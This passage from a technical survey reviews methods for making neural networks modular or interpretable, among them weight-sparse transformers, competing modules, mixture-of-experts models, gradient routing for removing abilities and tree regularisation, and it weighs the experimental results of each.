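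The same analysis applies to dropout. If dropout removes an activation h with probability p, the average squared change is ph², so dropout behaves like noise with α = 2. In the experiment, dropping 5 per cent of activations produced modular connections. This partly supports the LessWrong reader's idea that dropout might penalise connections, though dropout mainly penalises those that carry strong signals. Dropout could also make neurons duplicate one another, as Lange and colleagues had suggested. Modules may be more likely to separate on a task with four unrelated parts than on ordinary image classification.

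L1 did not produce modules here. In a small linear network that copied its inputs, it gave sparse connections with no clear groups. In the deeper network, it removed so many connections that the test for groups became unstable. Shi and colleagues' positive result for L1 doesn't contradict this finding, because they used different tasks and measured function. Together, the results suggest that L1 can separate the functions of weights more reliably than it can separate neurons into groups.

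### Robustness, generalisation and the need for data

The groups that form under the weighted-activity penalty seem to follow the task. When two of the four functions depended on a mixture of two inputs, the network combined those inputs in its first layer and kept four separate groups afterwards. When the task instead required mixing the results of two functions, the groups stayed separate until the last layer. Arbitrary groups would be unlikely to change with the task in this way.

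The amount of data needed to find the structure grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The network has to learn that changing one input has no effect on the other functions, which requires examples close together in every direction. If ten values per input were enough, four inputs would need about 10,000 combinations and eight would need 100 million. Qian, Liang and Fiete accept that the penalty doesn't avoid this problem. The problem could be serious for real tasks, which rarely have only a few cleanly separated inputs.

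With enough data, networks trained with the penalty were more robust to noisy activations than networks trained with L2, and the advantage appeared as the networks became modular. The researchers explain that a mixed network may depend on irrelevant inputs in ways that normally cancel out, and noise disrupts this cancellation. But modularity is probably not the whole explanation. The penalty estimates the error that this kind of noise causes, so reducing the penalty should improve robustness whether or not modules form.

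The researchers tested generalisation on networks they had built with separate parts, not on networks that the penalty had made modular. One task was to learn a bell-shaped function of two inputs from examples in which both inputs had the same sign. A network that processed the inputs separately before combining them was usually almost as accurate when the signs differed, while a fully connected network did much worse. In a similar experiment, the modular design failed in two or three of 20 runs, learning a different function that also fitted the training data. These results show that the right modules can help a network generalise, but they do not yet show that training with the penalty would produce the same benefit.

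With α = 2, the rescaling shortcut that affects the n-cut and C can also lower the penalty. Dividing a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 10 cuts the penalty on the incoming connections to a hundredth and leaves the penalty on the outgoing ones unchanged. Modules formed in these small networks despite the shortcut, but it could still weaken the penalty's effect on early layers.

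### Transformers with very few connections

L1 penalises connections, but a researcher can also limit their number directly. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did this with small language models trained on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained.

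The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a piece of text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it when every other part of the model was fixed at its average activation. The circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary model that predicted code about equally well. Removing a circuit from the intact model severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

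Counting connections favours sparse models because they have fewer connections between the same number of neurons. Successful predictions are better evidence that the circuits are understandable. One circuit decides how many closing brackets a list needs by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a stray bracket in an earlier comment would confuse the model, and that a very long list would dilute the signal. Both tricks worked on the complete model. The long-list trick also worked on ordinary models of similar ability, which suggests that they count brackets similarly.

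A small circuit is not necessarily a module, because its components may have many connections to the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 such connections, and the circuit uses only nine of them. The six main components of the bracket circuit have 283, and some less important parts have another 1,217. A person can follow these circuits on the tasks studied, but would have to follow the other connections too to know what the same components do elsewhere.

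Sparse wiring can have no natural boundaries. If every neuron in a large network connects to a few others chosen at random, the network is very sparse, but any sizeable group will usually have many connections to neurons outside it. Gao and colleagues also found that some concepts were spread over several neurons with other functions, especially in more complex tasks, though less so than in ordinary models.

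The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Making a model wider while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both its ability and its circuits. But the researchers had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. They spent about one working day understanding each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. That is much less than the ten person-years spent on an image classifier, but each circuit covers only one narrow choice.

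Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with small translators between their activations, so that they could study the ordinary model without replacing it. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A second test, on Python punctuation, had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

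A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained in one of these coding models, a matched pair of sparse and ordinary models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary ones. Even explaining every weight would not show whether the weights form groups. Gao and colleagues have released their models' weights, so other researchers could check this by comparing each model's n-cut with those of shuffled copies that have the same number of connections.

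## Choosing which group of neurons handles or learns each input

Most of the methods so far let every neuron respond to every input and every example change every weight. Researchers can instead let only one group of neurons respond to a given input, or let a given example change only some of the weights. Both approaches restrict how a group is used, and neither requires weak connections between groups.

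### Making modules compete for inputs

In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux and Haroun divide a layer into equal blocks of neurons and make the blocks compete for each input, without assigning any block a role. Their method has three steps.

1. Calculate each module's energy, which is the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared activations. A module whose neurons respond strongly has a high energy.
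2. Convert the energies into routing probabilities. With two modules, module 1 gets e^E₁ ÷ (e^E₁ + e^E₂), where E₁ and E₂ are the energies.
3. Keep the module with the highest probability and set all the others' activations to zero.

The network follows the same steps in training and in use. Within the layer, each classification error therefore changes only the module that won the input. Training also includes a routing penalty:

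total loss = task loss + α × (average entropy per input − entropy of average usage)

Entropy measures how evenly probabilities are spread. It is the sum of −p ln p over the modules, where p is each module's probability. It is 0 if one module has all the probability and ln 2, or about 0.693, if two modules have half each. The first term in the brackets is low when each input has a clear winner. The second is high when the modules win equally often across a batch, the examples the network processes in one training step. Rossigneux and Haroun set α to 0.1.

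Here are three ways in which two modules might share four inputs.

| | Module 1's probability for each input | Average entropy per input | Entropy of average usage | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear winners | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Module 1 wins everything | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| Even split | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.693 | −0.368 |

Without the balance term, the last two rows would tie at 0.325, and training could easily end in the wrong one. Suppose module 1 starts with a probability of 0.6 on all four inputs. Raising that probability lowers the entropy immediately, whereas moving an input to module 2 would first raise the entropy, which peaks at 0.5. Module 1 is also the only module that learns from classification errors, so its lead grows. The network ends up using half the layer for every input and leaving the other half unused.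 With the balance term, the entropy and balance terms cancel as long as all four probabilities are equal, and any small difference between the inputs grows until the modules share them.

The penalty does not depend on the labels. If the four inputs are two cats and two dogs, sending one cat and one dog to each module gives the same penalty, −0.368, as sending the cats to one module and the dogs to the other. Any match between modules and classes has to come from the task.

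The network can also satisfy the first term easily, by the same kind of rescaling that lowers the n-cut. Doubling the weights into the layer and halving those out of it doubles every energy. A probability of 0.9 then becomes 0.988, and the entropy per input falls from 0.325 to 0.066. A high probability for one module on each input is therefore weak evidence that the modules do different things.

### Do the modules match classes?

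Rossigneux and Haroun measured specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and the module that wins the image, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other. In the example, it is 0.693 if one module wins the cats and the other wins the dogs, and 0 if each module wins one cat and one dog. With four equally used modules, the highest possible value is ln 4, or 1.386.

They trained a small image classifier on ImageNet-100, which contains 100 of ImageNet's classes, and on CIFAR-100, and divided one layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For comparison, they trained an ordinary network and one with the clusterability loss, which penalises weights between fixed groups. All neurons stayed on in these two networks, and the "winner" was the block with the highest energy.

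| Training | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Mutual information | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.11 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 | 49.0% | 0.14 |
| Competing modules | 57.8% | 0.65 | 48.9% | 0.49 |

Competition brought the modules to nearly half of the maximum mutual information on ImageNet-100 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The clusterability loss hardly changed the mutual information, which supports Golechha and colleagues' conclusion about their own method. However, the table does not support Rossigneux and Haroun's statement that the clusterability loss damages accuracy. On both datasets, accuracy with the loss was almost the same as with the competing modules.

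The comparison is somewhat biased towards competition, because the routing penalty trains a network to make the winning module depend on the input, while nothing in ordinary training makes an arbitrary block of 128 neurons respond to particular classes. An ordinary network might do better if the researchers first grouped its neurons by their responses.

The study's fourth method, tested only on ImageNet-100, used a learned router, an extra set of weights that chooses the module. With four modules, it reached 57.6 per cent accuracy and a mutual information of 0.50, against 57.9 per cent and 0.64 for competing modules in the same set of runs. Those differences are within the variation between runs. With 16 modules, the learned router's accuracy fell to 51.0 per cent, with a mutual information of 0.90, while competing modules reached 56.8 per cent and 1.30.

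Part of the gain came from letting the modules also compete for neurons, which raised the mutual information from 0.41 to 0.64 with four modules. In this version, which produced the main results, each neuron belongs partly to several modules, so the modules are not strictly separate groups. A module can increase its share only if other modules' shares shrink.

Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as chance would predict. Rossigneux and Haroun also compared independently trained networks with four and eight modules. Of the pairs of classes that shared a module in the four-module network, 28 per cent also shared one in the eight-module network, compared with 14 per cent for random assignments. They describe this as a hierarchy in which broad specialists divide into narrower ones. But if each of four equal modules split evenly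 in two, about 48 per cent of pairs would stay together, so the hierarchy is only a loose one.

### Specialised modules that cannot work alone

To test whether the penalty was enough without switching off the losing modules, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same penalty but left all its modules on. Which module won still came to depend on the image's class. But the network performed poorly when they kept only the winning module for each image, because its modules had learned to rely on one another. A module can therefore respond selectively to dogs without being able to recognise them on its own.

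The reverse mismatch also reduced accuracy. When networks trained with one active module per layer were run with all modules active, accuracy fell from 58.1 to 53.5 per cent in a network with one modular layer, and from 59.4 to 36.2 per cent in a network with two.

A separate ablation test gave less impressive results than the mutual information did. The researchers assigned each class to the module that won it most often, then switched off one module at a time in networks with two divided layers. The table shows the average accuracy loss in percentage points from one run of each method.

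| Training | Earlier layer: own classes | Earlier layer: other classes | Later layer: own classes | Later layer: other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 19.9 | 13.1 |
| Clusterability loss | 37.4 | 15.5 | 24.5 | 10.6 |
| Competing modules | 22.4 | 11.4 | 27.3 | 9.2 |

In the earlier layer, switching off a competing module hurt its own classes by 11.0 points more than other classes. The ordinary network's gap was almost the same, at 10.6 points, despite its far lower mutual information. Competition had a clear advantage only in the later layer. The clusterability loss gave the largest gap in the earlier layer, but it divided the classes very unevenly. In the later layer, one of its modules had 86 of the 100 classes. Each competing module had between 23 and 28.

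Even in the competing network, ablating a module did not eliminate the network's ability to recognise the classes that module seemed to handle. With a module in the earlier layer turned off, accuracy on its classes was still about 37 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for guessing, so other modules could evidently classify many of those inputs.

Rossigneux and Haroun also tried the method on two standard architectures, ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer. Accuracy stayed within a percentage point of ordinary training, and mutual information rose above 1. All these networks classify images, and only one to three layers in each had modules.

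### Experts in language models

Some language models already use a similar structure, the mixture-of-experts layer. It contains several small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token (a word or part of one). The layer runs only the highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Developers use these layers mainly to add parameters without adding much computation per token.

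Experts do not automatically specialise in categories that a person would recognise. *MONET* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) examined OLMoE, an openly available mixture-of-experts model, and found no expert that met its test for specialising in any of 14 academic subjects. Having more experts seems to help. In image classifiers tested in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), one of 32 experts handled alligators, limousines and a quilt, but as the number of experts rose to 1,024, each increasingly specialised in a single class.

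Park and colleagues scaled this up to 262,144 experts in every layer of a language model. Storing that many separately would take too much memory, so they built each expert from two pieces. A layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and any first half can join any second half, which gives 512 × 512 combinations. The training loss has two extra terms, much like those of the competing modules, which reward using all the pieces equally and making one clear choice for each token.

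Some of the resulting experts were easy to label, such as one that responded to names of US states and another that responded to chemical formulas. Two different experts responded to "Bay", one in place names and the other at the start of "Bayesian". Labelling experts automatically was less reliable. When the researchers had the model describe an expert that responded to the word "cartilage", most of its descriptions fitted a membrane better than cartilage.

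MONET scored slightly lower than ordinary models on eight standard benchmarks. The better version of MONET with 1.4 billion parameters averaged 47.8 per cent, against 48.4 per cent for an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. At about 4 billion parameters, MONET averaged 51.1 per cent and the ordinary model 52.0 per cent.

Park and colleagues then deleted the experts that specialised in one subject and tested the model on all 14 subjects. Accuracy on the deleted subject fell by between 0.4 and 5.5 percentage points, usually more than on the others. These drops look small partly because the 1.4-billion-parameter models answered only about 35 per cent of the questions correctly, and guessing among the four possible answers would score 25 per cent. A version trained on computer code gave a clearer result. Deleting its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it could solve within 100 attempts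 by 30.6 points, while the average for five other languages fell by 1.1. For JavaScript, the corresponding drops were 9.1 and 1.4 points.

This is a good crossed test, since deleting each language's experts mainly damaged that language. But it shows separation between large sets of experts rather than between single experts. It also doesn't cover the attention heads, because MONET divides only the layers of ordinary neurons into experts.

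Later research examined the neurons inside experts. In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025), Yang, Venhoff and colleagues encouraged each expert to activate few neurons and made the router prefer experts with the fewest active neurons. They report that their model performed about as well as ordinary ones on chess and text and was much easier to interpret. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) tested how many neurons are needed to detect a concept. In mixture-of-experts models, one neuron was often nearly as good as many, while ordinary models usually needed several. This suggests less superposition, although a neuron that reliably signals a concept may still have other uses.

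It is still uncertain whether people can build a whole language model from parts this easy to interpret. A researcher extending MONET calls the approach a bet in the LessWrong post *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, and says that failure would at least help explain why such parts are harder to build into a model than to extract after training.

### Deciding which weights an example may change

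*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that determines which weights learn from each example, whereas routing in a mixture of experts determines which neurons run. Every neuron can help produce the answer, but when training works backwards to adjust the weights, a mask blocks changes outside the part of the network that a person has chosen for that kind of example. For instance, to give a model a removable virology module, developers let text about viruses change only certain neurons, and later delete those neurons.

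Cloud and colleagues argue that, when the labels are incomplete, routing works better than filtering out the virology text before training, because of an effect they call absorption. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, and output a + b on virology text, where the correct output is 1. Labelled virology text updates only a, while unlabelled text updates both. Each weight being updated moves by half of the remaining error.

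| | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After a labelled example | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After an unlabelled example | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Deleting *a* leaves an output of 0.25, so it removes three quarters of the ability even though half of the examples had no label. Filtering would have discarded the labelled example, but the model could still have learned the whole ability from the unlabelled one if training repeated it. With routing, *a* had already learned part of the answer, which left less error for *b* to learn from.

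Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues tried to remove a model's ability to write stories about forests, and compared their method, gradient routing, with DEMix, which runs text from each domain only through that domain's module. DEMix's stricter separation was a disadvantage when some of the forest stories had no label, because the general module learned from those stories and deleting the forest module removed nothing. Gradient routing still worked, and removed more than filtering did, but it also made the model worse at other stories.

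In a larger test, on a 0.7-billion-parameter model, the researchers routed 20 words and word fragments related to virology to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on biology text and by 1.9 on ordinary web text. The removal became selective only after a short period of further training, which repaired the general damage. The researchers then trained the model on two biology examples to see whether the ability would return. Afterwards, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology text, compared with 0.03 on web text.

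### Removing abilities from larger models

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) changed the method in two ways. They blocked changes to the weights, which leaks less than blocking the signal that flows back through the neurons. They also switched off the removable part when training on text confidently labelled as safe, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it.

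They trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same performance on other topics, it had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data. It needed about 6 per cent more computation to reach a given level on general text. Restoring the original level of biology knowledge took further training on 92 million tokens of biology text, about as many as after strict filtering. It took only 13 million after a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model. In separate models with 8 to 64 million parameters, less information leaked from unlabelled examples as size increased.

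In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave a single model several removable modules so that developers could offer different abilities to different users. Each layer has a large core module and a smaller module for each restricted topic. Training on text about a restricted topic always updates that topic's module, but updates the core only some of the time.

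The first test used children's stories with four restricted topics. The score was the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. With a topic's module on, the score averaged 0.95, close to the 0.96 of separate models trained on filtered data. With one topic's module off, the score on that topic was 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. Removing the module therefore left the model about as good at that topic as an ordinary model 61 per cent of the way through training. Some remaining ability is probably unavoidable, since a model trained on thousands of other stories can predict much of a new one.

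Roland and colleagues report a similar match between their method and filtering on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, in models with up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models on removed topics widened with model size, and their method followed it closely. Their method supported five combinations of abilities with one training run instead of five.

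The most recent work, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), routed examples of unwanted behaviour into a removable part of existing language models with up to 32 billion parameters. Removing that part largely eliminated the behaviour, often including forms nobody had labelled. But the paper describes its evidence for absorption as weak and notes that the removable part can also pick up skills the model needs.

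### What people lose by naming the modules

With gradient routing, people choose a part's label before training and can check it directly with a deletion test. In MONET or a network with competing modules, training forms the parts first, and people then look for labels and may choose wrong ones. Choosing the labels first avoids much of Shah's worry that nobody would recognise the modules in a finished network.

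However, this method works only for abilities that someone anticipated and could find examples of, whereas Filan was worried about what no one had foreseen. For example, a virology module doesn't help if the danger comes from something that has no module. Cloud and colleagues have a narrower aim than Filan. They argue that developers may not need to understand a whole network if they can control a few properties that matter for safety.

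A module's label also doesn't explain how the module works. Developers could delete a virology module, or monitor when it is active, without knowing any of the steps it takes to produce an answer. Filan wanted pseudocode, and a label for thousands of neurons gives far less detail than that.

A module can also learn more than its label covers. In one of Cloud and colleagues' models, training updates from the word "California" could reach only one dimension of the residual stream across 13 layers. After training, that dimension was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento. This helps with removal, because removing the dimension also removes related material that has no label. But it also means that researchers who want to understand a module still have to examine what it learned, even when they chose its label themselves.

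Some abilities may not be separable from others. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing the dangerous ability may unavoidably harm the ordinary one. Competing modules don't need labels, but a person still chooses how many there are, and the task determines how they specialise. Training a classifier to name animals does not favour forming a module for photographs taken at night, for example.

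### Are these methods regularisers?

The routing penalty for competing modules is a regulariser, and Rossigneux and Haroun conclude that the loss alone can make a network modular. Their control suggests otherwise, because the penalty without the switching produced modules that could not work separately. The switching changes the network's architecture, since it applies when the network is used as well as during training. MONET likewise combines two penalties with an architectural change, in its case a new kind of layer.

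Gradient routing adds no term to the loss, and in general no added term could have the same effect. In the model with weights a and b, a labelled example updates a by an amount that shrinks as b grows, because a larger b leaves less error. The example never updates b, whatever the value of a. If both updates followed the gradient of a single loss, the effect of b on a's update would have to equal the effect of a on b's update. The first effect is negative and the second is zero, so no single loss can produce both updates.

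Like a regulariser, the method still favours some solutions over others. Any a and b that add up to 1 solve the task perfectly, and routing steers training towards solutions in which a makes up most of the total, much as L1 favours solutions with fewer connections. Routing and L1 can also be combined. Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of digits into 32 numbers, routing the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the rest. They had found that a network trained on only half of the digits could compress the others well too, so blocking the updates might not have kept the digits apart without the L1 penalty they added on the 32 numbers. A separate decoder given only the last 16 numbers could then redraw the digits 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced nearly the same image every time.

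## Tree regularisation and how it differs from modularity regularisation

The methods so far are all meant to divide a network into parts. Tree regularisation, which Filan cited as evidence that training can find transparent networks, instead penalises a network if a small decision tree cannot imitate its predictions. The penalty depends only on those predictions, not on how the network is wired. A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions about the input, such as "is the patient's breathing rate above 30?", and each answer leads either to another question or to a prediction.

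Wu, Hughes and colleagues introduced tree regularisation in *Beyond Sparsity* (2017). They wanted networks whose predictions a doctor could work through by hand in a reasonable time. A person can do this with a small decision tree, but not with even a modest network.

### From predictions to a path length

The penalty takes four steps to calculate.

1. Run the network on a set of training examples and turn each output into a yes or a no.
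2. Fit a decision tree to these answers, ignoring the correct labels.
3. Prune the tree by removing parts that do not help it imitate the network on held-out examples.
4. Count the questions on each example's path through the tree and take the average.

The result is the average path length, and the loss becomes

total loss = task loss + λ × average path length

Suppose a network predicts which of 100 patients will need a ventilator, and a tree with three questions reproduces its answers.

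| Path through the tree | Patients | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate above 30 | 50 | 1 |
| Breathing rate 30 or below, blood oxygen normal | 30 | 2 |
| Breathing rate 30 or below, blood oxygen low, then a question about age | 20 | 3 |

The average path length is (50 × 1 + 30 × 2 + 20 × 3)/100, or 1.7. If only 20 patients finished after the first question and 50 needed all three, it would be 2.3, although the tree would still contain three questions. Wu and colleagues preferred this measure to tree size because a person working out one prediction follows only one path. Counting every question would also penalise a tree that handles most patients quickly but needs long branches for a few unusual ones.

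A decision tree needs no questions to imitate a network that gives the same output for every input, so the path length is 0. Only the task loss prevents training from producing such a network.

### A penalty without a gradient

Gradient descent cannot use this penalty directly. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so the tree does not change and the gradient is zero. When an answer does flip, the path length may jump.

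Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second network to estimate the path length from all the first network's weights. To get training examples, they took the first network's weights at various points in training, fitted a tree each time and recorded the true path length. Unlike the tree-fitting step, the second network has a gradient, which shows how each weight in the first network affects the estimate.

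Good estimates were hard to get. Each training step supplied only one new example, so the researchers added random sets of weights and weights from separate, unregularised training runs. They also discarded old examples, because these no longer resembled the current network, and retrained the second network periodically. With 100 hidden neurons, the second network fitted its examples well but its estimates soon deteriorated, so the researchers used 25 instead.

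The researchers expected the second network, the estimator, to be much smaller than the first. It has fewer neurons, but it needs 25 weights for every weight in the first. Their largest sepsis network had 41,400 parameters, so its estimator needed more than a million weights, which they typically trained on about 100 examples at a time. The same design would need about 3 billion weights for GPT-2 small.

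### Accuracy at a given path length

In the first test, a network had to separate points above a parabola from points below it. Strong L1 and L2 penalties reduced the boundary to nearly a straight line. Tree regularisation produced a staircase of horizontal and vertical segments, which followed the curve better while keeping the path length below 5.

The other tests used recurrent networks on data that change over time:

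- a synthetic task with seven informative features and seven irrelevant ones
- hourly records of 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with five outcomes to predict
- records of 53,236 patients with HIV, with 15 outcomes
- recordings of 630 speakers, in which the network had to detect consonants such as "b" and "g" that stop the flow of air

Wu and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows one regularised network from each task. Path lengths for sepsis and HIV are totals over several outcomes.

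| Task | Plain tree: AUC | Path length | Ordinary network: AUC | Path length | Tree-regularised network: AUC | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.92 | 29.4 | 0.93 | 37.1 | 0.91 | 9.1 |
| Speech | 0.87 | 59.2 | 0.96 | 69.0 | 0.90 | 28.4 |
| Sepsis (ventilation) | 0.85 | 76.2 | 0.88 | 94.2 | 0.83 | 48.2 |
| HIV (death) | 0.76 | 62.2 | 0.82 | 67.2 | 0.82 | 49.8 |

On the speech task, the regularised network was more accurate than a plain tree with twice the path length. L1 and L2 did worse than tree regularisation at short path lengths on every task. On the synthetic data, they needed a path length above 25 to reach an AUC of 0.9, compared with about 10 for tree regularisation. On sepsis, tree regularisation's AUC for individual outcomes was 0.05 to 0.1 higher than that of L1 and L2 at path lengths of 2 to 10.

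The claim that none of this sacrifices predictive power is too strong, as the speech and sepsis rows show. In the paper's appendix, an ordinary sepsis network with five hidden units instead of 100 and no tree penalty had a path length of 45.4 and an AUC of 0.88 for ventilation. It beat the regularised network in the table on all five outcomes. On the HIV data, a five-unit network did much worse than the regularised one at predicting death (0.68 against 0.82) and somewhat worse at predicting whether patients would take their drugs as directed, but slightly better on the other two outcomes in the appendix. Developers would therefore need to try smaller networks before concluding that they need the penalty.

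Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, reached an AUC of 0.82 for ventilation with an average path length of 32.5. Reducing the large network's path length to 26.1 lowered its AUC to 0.68. Logistic regression is simple by most standards, but a tree needs many questions to imitate a weighted sum. Average path length measures only one kind of simplicity, which is how much a model resembles a tree.

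A sepsis specialist looked at two of the trees and found the ventilation tree sensible because it relied on measures of breathing. The mortality tree was stranger, since it gave some young patients without organ failure a high risk of death and some patients with organ failure a low one, which led to ideas about what was missing from the data. The feedback suggests that doctors can learn something from the trees, but it doesn't measure how well doctors can predict what the network will do.

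Tree regularisation made training moderately slower. On speech, a pass through the data took 3,977 seconds with it and 2,117 without, consistent with the paper's claim that it less than doubles the time, but on sepsis the ratio was 2.45. The times with tree regularisation include retraining the second network, which the researchers did only once every 25 passes, so the average increase on speech was about 4 per cent.

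### When the network and the tree disagree

Wu and colleagues report that the networks and their trees agreed on about 85 to 90 per cent of test examples, but the individual figures range from 81 per cent for deaths in hospital to 93 per cent for several other outcomes. These percentages need a baseline, because if a network predicts survival for 90 per cent of patients, a tree that always predicts survival will agree with it 90 per cent of the time.

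Some disagreement between the tree and the network comes from the shape of the network's boundary. Suppose a network outputs yes when one input is larger than another, and both inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The boundary is a diagonal line, but each question in the tree can only split the inputs along a horizontal or vertical line. The best tree with one question disagrees with the network on 25 per cent of inputs. Two questions per path reduce this to 12.5 per cent, three to 6.25 per cent, and each further question halves it. All the disagreements lie near the diagonal, where the two inputs are almost equal.

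Errors like these are fairly harmless, but others might not be. For the sepsis data, the researchers required every end point of the tree to cover at least 1,000 examples, about 1 per cent of the patient-hours in the training data, so the tree cannot have a separate end point for a rarer group, even if the network treats that group very differently. Filan was worried about this kind of case, in which a system behaves well until it meets something unusual.

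A low penalty does not rule this out, because the penalty measures the tree's path length, not how well the tree matches the network. If the network's answers follow a pattern too fine for the tree to capture, pruning may remove most of the tree's questions, and the path length is then short because the tree failed to imitate the network.

Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) do not want perfect agreement between the network and the tree. They explain in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* that the network should be free to depart from the tree on examples that a small tree handles badly. This can be tested, because when two models give different yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 12 per cent of examples and the network is 3 percentage points more accurate overall, then the network alone is right on 7.5 per cent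 of examples and the tree alone on 4.5 per cent. The tree would still be right in more than a third of the disagreements, so a hospital might do well to send all such cases to a doctor.

A tree and a network can also give the same yes-or-no answers when the scores behind those answers differ. Kumar (2026), in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks*, studied this for networks with one hidden layer. For functions of one input, the paper's measure of complexity depends mainly on how much the slope changes. A score that rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1 has a complexity of 2, because its slope changes from 0 to 1 and back. If it rises over a distance of 0.01, the complexity is 200. A tree's output jumps instantly, so its complexity is infinite. Yet all three give the same answers if they cross the threshold at the same point. Kumar proves that these networks can match a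 tree's decisions with finite complexity, but can't match its jumps. A doctor who also uses the network's probabilities might therefore find the tree a poor guide to them.

### The case for regularising towards interpretability

Tree regularisation is one example of a more general idea. Developers could take any kind of algorithm that people understand, test how well it can approximate a network during training, and penalise the network when the approximation is poor. This makes it more likely that the trained network has a simple explanation.

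Supporters of the idea distinguish between simulating a single decision and simulating the whole method, which means studying it for a few hours and then carrying it out with a pen and blank paper. In principle, a person could simulate the method of a chess program that examines millions of positions, because its rules are short, even though nobody could repeat its calculations in a reasonable time. Nobody could simulate an ordinary network this way, because nobody could remember its weights.

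Critics reply that a large decision tree also fails, because nobody could remember all its questions. Penalising average path length does little to prevent large trees, since a tree with 10 questions on every path can have 1,024 end points. Wu and colleagues describe trees with path lengths up to 25 as small enough to simulate by hand. That is reasonable for one patient at a time, but it does not mean that a person can grasp the whole tree.

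Another objection is that a network that performs well on a complex task, such as image classification, would need a large tree. The tree's questions would also be hard to interpret, because "Is pixel 412 brighter than 0.3?" means very little to a person. Wu and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that they had no solution for inputs of this kind. The 2021 journal version of *Optimizing for Interpretability* added benchmark image datasets, and in its abstract Wu and colleagues again claim that tree-regularised models are easier to simulate than those trained with L1 or L2. Even if the trees for those datasets are short, questions about individual pixels remain hard to interpret.

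Another criticism of tree regularisation is that the tree and the network disagree in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, so the tree won't explain what goes wrong in those cases. Tree regularisation also gives no particular reason to expect a network that is easier to look inside, because two networks that make the same predictions receive the same penalty, however tangled one of them is internally. This weakens the response that nobody has to rely on the tree because the real aim is a network that is easier to understand.

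### Why not use the tree?

If a tree imitates the network closely enough to explain it, a developer could deploy the tree and discard the network. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes simple imitations of complex models as something a user can reason with directly. It suggests fitting them with methods that find the best tree under limits such as a maximum depth.

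The usual argument for keeping the network, that it is more accurate than a plain tree with the same path length, relies on trees trained on the correct labels. A tree trained to imitate a regularised network might be better. *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) reports that an HIV specialist who was shown one tree of each kind preferred the imitation, because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus. So it may be worth training a network just to obtain a better tree. Deciding whether to keep the network requires measuring how often the imitation gives the correct answer, and the network is worth keeping only if the difference in accuracy justifies the loss of clarity.

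One can also train a tree directly by gradient descent. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) does this for bridge maintenance decisions. It starts with a soft tree, in which each question is a weighted combination of many features. An L1 penalty shrinks the weights, often until a question depends on only one feature. The method then converts the soft tree into an ordinary one with yes-or-no answers, and removes questions that have no effect and paths that contradict themselves. Since the finished tree makes the decisions itself, no separate explanation has to match it.

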